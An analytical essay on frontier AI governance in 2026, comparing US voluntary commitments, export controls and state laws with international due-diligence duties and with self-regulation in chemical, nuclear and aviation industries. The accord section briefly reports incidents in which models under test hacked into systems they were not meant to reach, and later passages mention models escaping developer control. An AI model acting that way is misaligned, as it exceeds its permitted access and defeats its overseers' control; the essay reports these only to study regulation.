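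Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI agreed, under government pressure, to offer its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor, which analyses political risk for businesses, worried that such moves would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week after that announcement, a coalition of groups that praised the administration's aims wrote to Trump asking him to release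 the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters here because the duty of prevention can require a state to notify and consult the countries it might endanger. If the framework stops a developer from letting another government test a model, the United States may be withholding information it ought to provide.

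### Congress in the autumn

A statute was the obvious way to settle this, but Congress did not pass one. A bill already before Congress, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers to put their most powerful systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance.

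Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse in late September 2026 and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The risk that rules will become obsolete is a weak reason to have none, and a better reason to give an agency the power to update them. Nor does international law excuse a state because its legislature cannot agree, since the legislature is an organ of the state like any other.

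### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House obtained another set of promises instead of a statute. Trump and six executives signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump ordered the name change the same day.

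Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which later accounts list under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

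- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well;
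- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The design resembles the way banks manage risk. It is sensible, and it is firmer than the Paris Call on outside assessment. The clause on hacking responded to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models under test had got into systems they were not supposed to reach. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

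But the accord leaves the important details to the companies. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to intervene. None of the four layers provides for licensing or inspecting the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. Congress faced the same question about financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 it created a public board to inspect them.

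The accord has no penalties and, as Mascellino notes, creates no regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also compared it to a constitution and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The vice president said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

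A moral obligation may well influence executives who have signed in front of the president and each other. But Trump's description of the agreement as morally binding would be unhelpful to the United States in an international court. It implies that the agreement isn't legally binding, and due diligence requires a state to have some means of enforcement. Trump did say that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. However, that would mostly punish users after the harm had occurred, when the state's duty is to prevent it.

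Supporters of the accord can argue that it was never meant to be final. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but said that it left questions unanswered. The clause on codification would support a legal argument that the accord is a stopgap if the administration were drafting a bill, but the president opposes one.

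### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names its leader as the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, and its members as including the vice president and the treasury secretary. In early December the force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

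| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

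The dates make the promises easier to check than those of 2023, and the government itself acted by helping to set them. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start without knowing what to measure the company against. The standards will be internal, so each company can write its own. If a company misses a deadline, the government can complain but cannot impose a penalty under the accord.

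### Regulation without published rules

Whether all this amounts to the "national system" of law, procedure and enforcement that the ICJ described depends partly on how one sees the events of June. Conner and the Center for American Progress both call the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center adds that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market is unlikely to refuse to show the government its own next model.

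They meant this as a criticism, or at least a warning, but it is also the best argument the United States has. A court examines what a state did, not just what the state called it. If no major developer can in practice release a frontier model without the government's consent, the country has something close to the prior authorisation that the International Law Commission wanted for hazardous activities. Export-control law is also legislation, with heavy fines and prison sentences for violations, and the government proved that it could use this law within days.

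To make the argument, however, the United States would have to contradict its own executive order, which states that it creates no such requirement. It would also have to answer the objection in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Officials with that much discretion can stop a dangerous model, but they can just as easily allow its release because its developer is in favour or a foreign rival is catching up.

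Heath's objection is stronger under international law, for three reasons. A company cannot adapt its safety practices to criteria it has not seen. Another country cannot tell whether the United States is taking care or merely acting when a model alarms someone. And the courts asked for rules applied with vigilance, which suggests something more regular than two interventions in two weeks. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact tests might help people misuse a model. That would justify withholding parts of the framework, but hardly the names of the models it covers.

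Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing AI harm because they restrict who may receive a technology without setting how safe it must be. Keeping a model from foreign users does protect other countries from attackers who would have used it. But even with the June ban, the law did not address cases where an American user's AI agent damages a hospital abroad, or where a model escapes its developer's control before release.

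The United States is best described as having parts of a national system without the rules that would connect them. For cyberattacks, it could point to the June order, its use of export controls and its own testing, and a court might give it considerable credit. For biological weapons and loss of control, it would depend much more on the accord and on the state laws that the administration dislikes. It could not argue that it lacked the means to act on any of these risks, because a government that could take a company's two best models off the market in June can also require that company to have a safety plan.

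### Can repeal be a breach?

An injured state might also argue that the January 2025 revocation fell short of due diligence because it removed protection that the United States already had in place. Customary law contains no general rule against relaxing regulations. The river treaty in *Pulp Mills* did forbid it, but only for the two countries that had signed. The UN committee on economic and social rights has said since 1990 that "deliberately retrogressive measures" need full justification, though it was interpreting a treaty that the United States has signed but never ratified.

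Governments also need to be able to correct mistakes. A new administration may think that an old rule cost too much, duplicated another or aimed at the wrong danger, and repealing it for such reasons does not necessarily make anyone less safe. The 2023 order was modest. It required reports, and its implementing regulations were unfinished. The government also kept its voluntary arrangements for testing models after the revocation. A claimant would struggle to show that the revocation alone caused an accident years later.

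Even so, a repeal can contribute to a breach, depending on whether the remaining protection is adequate for the danger the government knows or should know about. The ITLOS seabed chamber said in 2011 that measures which are diligent enough at one time may cease to be so as knowledge improves. By that standard, a state that keeps the same protections while a risk grows may fail to meet its duty, and one that weakens them will fail sooner. The 2023 order had also required developers to supply the kind of information that the ICJ expects a capable state to seek, whereas from January 2025 the federal government had to ask them to provide it voluntarily.

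The repealed order would also be useful evidence that the United States recognised the danger in 2023 and thought a reporting duty was feasible. The United States would then find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable or that regulation was impractical. The administration could reply that its predecessor had exaggerated the danger, but a court would decide that for itself.

A claimant would make its strongest case by presenting the revocation as part of a sequence, along with the pressure on state laws and the president's opposition to a federal law. The United States would point to the June order and the accord, which put the government closer to frontier development by late 2026 than it had been a year before. That answer has some force, because a court judging an accident in 2027 would look mainly at the arrangements in place that year, and much less at how the country had reached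 them.

### Britain, Japan and China

Other host states also rely on voluntary commitments, to varying degrees. Britain's approach is closest to that of the United States. It has no statute on frontier AI in force, although the Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds, which is better evidence of public vigilance than most countries can offer. But the institute depends on developers for access and cannot order them to change or withhold a model. Britain would also find it awkward to argue that pledges are enough, because it signed the Paris Call.

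Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 says that companies should cooperate with the government's AI policies and lets officials investigate cases of harm and give guidance, but it sets no penalties. The Act is formally legislation, and ITLOS listed administrative guidance among the methods of enforcement, but a company that ignored the guidance would face little except embarrassment. Japan can reasonably argue that it needs less regulation because it hosts far less frontier development than the United States.

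China relies least on voluntary commitments. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules, and those whose services can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety. In form, this is much closer to a national system than anything the US federal government has.

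China's regulation of AI has a serious gap when measured against the duty of prevention. The 2023 rules largely concern content, and they exempt developers that do not serve the public inside China. A model offered only to foreigners would fall outside them, although foreigners are the people the duty protects. China's official guidance on the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons and loss of control over AI, is not binding.

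In late 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that favours light, sector-by-sector regulation, close work with industry and no new regulatory agencies. The United States could cite this as only weak evidence that other governments do not think international law requires more, because the text is non-binding and a country can endorse it while regulating frontier AI through existing agencies. China, for example, endorsed the principles and kept its filing system. But the endorsement does suggest that few of the governments entitled to demand binding American rules are eager to do so.

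## Is self-regulation faster and better informed than law?

Developers can revise their own safety rules much faster than a legislature can pass a statute, and they know more about their models than any government does. Defenders of self-regulation rely mainly on these two advantages. They are good reasons to involve developers in writing technical rules but much weaker reasons for making compliance voluntary, because a company that takes precautions its competitors skip is at a disadvantage.

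### The case for letting companies go first

Some of the best arguments for voluntary commitments come from people who take the dangers of AI seriously. Wildeford points out that good rules are hard to write in advance, when the safeguards are as new as the risks and few people have studied the harms. A rule that prevents a small harm can also block a much larger benefit. Wildeford's examples are driverless cars, which are probably already safer than human drivers but face a slow rollout, and an American environmental law whose reviews can delay clean energy projects for years. If developers try a safeguard voluntarily, legislators can see whether it works before requiring it of everyone.

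On this view, pledges are a step toward regulation. A company writes an internal policy, and governments then persuade several companies to make joint commitments. Practices that work spread through the industry, and legislators make them compulsory if too many companies ignore them. Wildeford says aviation safety developed this way. Courts may also act before legislators do. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so a widely kept promise can become a standard that victims enforce by suing.

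American state law has so far followed industry practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California's governor signed a law requiring large developers to publish one.

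The Trump administration's version of the argument is more about competition. Its AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes its main aim as ensuring that the United States prevails over China in AI. Officials who think this way fear that premature rules will slow American companies or push their work abroad, where the United States would have less influence over it.

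*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes three general mechanisms by which, according to supporters, self-regulation could work without penalties. Companies can shame a careless competitor, even in a closed meeting of chief executives. They can also come to share new values, and they can teach each other better methods, which costs little when the methods also save money. All three mechanisms are plausible for AI developers, whose researchers often know each other and move between companies.

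### Five years against five weeks

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators later had to rework the text to cover such models. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Anthropic, by contrast, issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026.

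In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier AI models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they had since taken over most of the programming at the biggest developers.

The comparison between the Act and the framework unfairly favors the company, though. The EU was creating a legal system for many kinds of AI in 27 countries, while Anthropic was editing a document it already had. Quick changes are also not always improvements, since the first of those five versions removed Anthropic's commitment to pause. It would be fairer to compare a company's revisions with a regulator's use of delegated powers, which a legislature grants so that an agency can fill in or update the details of a law.

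Statutory details do go out of date quickly. A commentary in Lawfare objected that many American bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not cover future models. Suppose a statute covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations. The statute would not cover that model, although it would be just as dangerous.

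The AI Act deals with this problem by letting the Commission change the Act's computing threshold. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. These procedures are slower than a company editing its own policy, but they take far less than five years.

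Governments can act faster still in an emergency. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash in 2019, and the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's two best models off the market almost at once in June 2026. Old laws with broad wording can also cover new technology without amendment. Wildeford recounts how the communications regulator used a 1991 law on automated phone calls to fine a political consultant $6 million for calls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice.

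Delegating power to an agency does not guarantee speed. The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rules under the 2023 order. A legislature must also pass a statute before an agency can use the powers in it, and Congress has not done so for frontier AI. The speed argument therefore supports a short statute that leaves the details to an agency. It also supports passing that statute early, because quick revisions cannot make up for starting five years late.

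Wildeford accepts much of this. Voluntary commitments lead to good law when an industry has time to learn from its failures. In 1911 a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed and killed 78 people, and the state then passed its first dam safety law. A catastrophe caused by AI might leave much less chance to learn. Wildeford also doubts that there is time to move from commitments to law in this way when AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. If so, the speed of AI progress makes regulators' work harder, but it also shortens the time for which anyone can safely rely on pledges.

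Even in aviation, the voluntary stage was shorter than supporters of self-regulation suggest. Leading figures in the industry asked Congress to require federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, and it did so in 1926, when American passenger airlines had barely begun. Airlines and manufacturers later developed many safety practices themselves, but under a law that let the government ground unsafe aircraft.

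The ICJ's climate opinion also limits how long a state can treat pledges as an experiment. The Court said that the available technology affects what one can reasonably expect of a state. It expects states to use readily available technology that can address a risk, although cost may matter too. By that reasoning, once several developers have shown that a safeguard works and that they can afford it, a host state has less excuse for not requiring it.

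### Who knows what about a model

The argument that companies are better informed is harder to answer. A developer knows what it trained a model on, can run thousands of experiments on it, and usually finds out what it can do before outsiders know it exists. In April 2026, the US government reacted to a capability that a company had discovered and chosen to disclose. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to explore government review before release for the first time under President Trump. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe".

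Governments have since built up considerable expertise of their own. By mid-2026, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Its testers can compare unreleased models from competing companies, which no single developer can do. A government may also hold secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that would help it judge how dangerous a model is.

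But these testers, like their British counterparts, depend on companies voluntarily giving them access. The government therefore knows least about the company least willing to cooperate, which may well be the one it most needs to examine.

A state's lack of information about AI risks is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because paragraph 283 of the ICJ's opinion requires states "to actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to judge a risk, and the United States has the capacity to do so. If its officials know too little about a frontier model because the developer won't show it to them, Congress can require the developer to give them access. A host state that could get the information by passing a law would find it hard to use its ignorance as a defence.

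Some developers now agree that the law should close this gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, including placing outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants. An on-site evaluator would still know less than the developer's own staff, but probably enough to notice when a safety report left something out.

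It's also easy to overestimate what developers know. According to the Lawfare commentary, Amodei has repeatedly said that nobody can entirely understand the technology. Outside reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a rise in risk. Even a company that fully understands a danger may have strong reasons not to act on it.

### Why a careful company loses

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to spend six months making a new model safer. The table gives each company's hypothetical profit in billions of dollars.

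| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **A races** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Both companies would rather be cautious together, and earn 8 each, than race together and earn 5. But A earns more by racing whatever B does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if B is cautious, and 5 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true of B, so they both race and earn 5 each instead of 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford thinks it describes AI developers well.

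A promise not to race helps only if breaking it costs the company more than it gains by racing. If the company loses $1 billion in reputation by breaking its word, racing still earns $9 billion rather than $8 billion against a cautious competitor, and $4 billion rather than $2 billion against one that races. A $4 billion fine instead would change both decisions, because racing would earn only $6 billion against a cautious competitor and $1 billion against a racing one. If the fine applied equally to both companies, neither would have reason to resent it, since both would be cautious and earn $8 billion each instead of $5 billion.

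The problem is milder if the companies themselves fear a disaster. Suppose A thinks racing alone is so risky that it is worth only 7, not 10, and B agrees. Each now prefers to be cautious as long as the other is, and they need trust more than punishment. Anthropic's conditional promises, which apply only when it is confident its competitors are taking the same precautions, make sense in this case. But someone still has to check those precautions, and a company cannot easily inspect its competitors' unreleased models.

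In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

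Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that an executive whose company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public should set the pace. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but sincerity isn't enough. As the table shows, even two sincere companies may race if being the only careful one would put either too far behind.

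Countries face a similar problem, which is the strongest part of the competitiveness argument. If company A is American and company B is Chinese, an American fine changes only A's profits. A strict American law might slow A without making the world much safer. But it could at least govern competition among the leading American developers. The four with headquarters in California haven't left since the state's frontier AI law came into force, although that law is so light that this proves little about whether they would stay under a stricter one.

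International law does not let a state neglect a danger on the grounds that another state might neglect it more. The customary duty binds every state, including any that a developer might move to. Fear of losing an industry may be a good reason to choose a cheaper rule, and a very good reason to seek a common rule with China, but it does not reduce the danger to neighbouring countries.

Other critics worry that regulation will protect the leading companies from competition. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. This can happen, especially if compliance is costly and the rules apply to companies of every size. Legislators can reduce the risk by exempting smaller developers, as several states have done. Self-regulation has the same weakness, because the largest companies usually have the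 most influence over an industry's voluntary standards.

### A limit on voluntary slowdowns

In the United States, it may be illegal for companies to solve the two-company problem by agreeing to be cautious together. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four named plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would give customers less for their money.

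Most of the alleged agreement took place in public. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

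The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between companies controlled it. The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down for safety by itself or asks the government for regulation. In the table's terms, A could be cautious alone and earn 2, but A and B could not agree to be cautious together and earn 8 each.

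The allegations are unproven, and it may be difficult to show that executives who praised an essay had made an agreement, but the legal risk is real. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that such an argument should be made to Congress. Companies have more freedom to develop common safety tests than to agree on how fast they will improve their products, because the tests need not restrict what anyone sells.

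Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, Fortune reports. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

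The administration's suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to slow down might use the agreement to protect their profits. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the pace instead, but the president also opposes a federal law. If the companies may not agree to slow down and the government will not require it, each company can only slow down on its own, and its competitors can take advantage of that.

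### Promises in the chemical industry

Other hazardous industries have tried self-regulation for much longer than AI developers have. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association created after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox studied the program, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

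King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, by following 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's chemical releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some of the calculations suggested that they improved more slowly.

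The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry also cut its total toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members kept improving at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

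Later research found a worse effect on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for dirtier companies being more likely to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

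The programme seems to have done much better on accidents. Estimates for the same period suggest it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the correction used for which companies joined. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers will take most care over failures that hurt their own business, such as a chatbot that embarrasses them. They may take less care over a danger that falls mainly on people abroad, which is the kind the duty of prevention concerns.

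Responsible Care also shows how a voluntary code can protect a careless company. King and Lenox warn that members can use the programme as a "smoke screen", since outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all have signed the same code. After an accident, a member could cite its participation as evidence that it had followed common practice. Wildeford's point about negligence suits is that an industry's usual practice can help victims sue a company that falls short of it, but when that practice is poor, a company can use it as a defence.

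The association later required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, before and after the change. Their preliminary results showed no statistically significant effect on members' emissions. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not that it had kept its pollution below a particular level. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures while its model was still dangerous.

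Audits can work when auditors are independent and a regulator acts on what they find. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors who were made more independent reported pollution more accurately and plants then polluted less. The average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, and all of it came from the plants that polluted most, which had the most reason to fear a penalty.

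Researchers could discover that Responsible Care was failing to reduce pollution only because a law requires American plants to report their emissions to the federal government. King and Lenox, who used those reports, remark that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is still one of those industries, because outsiders who want to know whether a developer's safeguards work must usually start from what the developer has decided to publish.

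### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear power is the best example for defenders of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and spread good practice. It rated every plant and showed the utilities' chief executives each other's results. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. King and Lenox discuss research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

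It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving none for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. The institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had few members, and government regulation limited how much they competed. It also had the backing of the commission, which could take away a plant's licence and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

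Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few leading companies, and a disaster at one would probably cause trouble for all the others. But AI developers compete fiercely, while the nuclear utilities mostly did not. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act as an outside threat of sorts, but a developer cannot easily tell what would prompt it to act. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on the same research into Responsible Care, stresses that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members. The nuclear institute is therefore good evidence for self-regulation alongside a licensing authority, but not in place of one.

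A licensing authority needs to know enough to judge what it licenses. An American manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, but the FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The employees know the aircraft best, and the agency would need far more staff to do the work itself. AI developers give the same reasons for self-regulation. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

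Boeing had added software to the aircraft that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, using data from a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials. Boeing had also been under commercial pressure to keep up with a new model from its competitor Airbus.

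The case weakens both sides of the argument. The law required certification, and the FAA approved the aircraft anyway, so a statute does not protect people if officials depend on a company for what they know. The company knew more than the FAA, but that did not prevent the harm either. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who check aircraft on the agency's behalf. Congress kept delegation, which had helped make flying extraordinarily safe and covered work that the FAA could not have done entirely by itself.

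### Writing the rules and having to obey them

The arguments from speed and expertise are mostly about who should write technical rules. Developers are often the right people to propose a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to replace the test when they find a better one. A statute that specified every detail of the test would soon be out of date. But these are not reasons to let a company skip the test or release a model that fails it.

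A state can make a duty binding without fixing the technical details in law. Uruguay, for example, required its pulp mill to meet the standards of the best available technology. Such a rule can keep up with technical progress without a new law, because the mill's duty stays the same as engineers improve the technology. A legislature could similarly require developers to use the best current test for dangerous capabilities and leave the choice of test to people who can change it within weeks.

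One good argument for keeping compliance optional for a while is that when nobody yet knows whether a safeguard works, requiring it may force every company to make the same mistake. This applied to much of AI safety in July 2023, when companies made their first promises to the White House. It applies less to safeguards that several developers have now used for years, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

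## What must a state add to make voluntary commitments enough?

A state can let developers write most of their own safety rules and still make those rules binding. American law already gives developers' promises some force. California makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, courts can use a common industry promise to judge whether a company was careless, and officials can sue a company that misleads the public about its safety. These measures give companies more reason to keep their promises. But a company can still promise too little, so a state that wants to rely on commitments also has to set a minimum and check that companies meet it.

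### Binding companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

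New York's RAISE Act is similar, because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
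| Publish and follow own framework | Required | Required |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. In California, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

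OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of not doing so for its latest models and said this may have broken SB 53. Before 2026, a critic could only have complained about a broken promise, but California's attorney general can now seek a penalty for such a failure.

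The main weakness of these laws is that the company still decides how strict its framework will be. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause less than two months after the law came into force. Nothing suggests that SB 53 prompted this decision, but a law like this does give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

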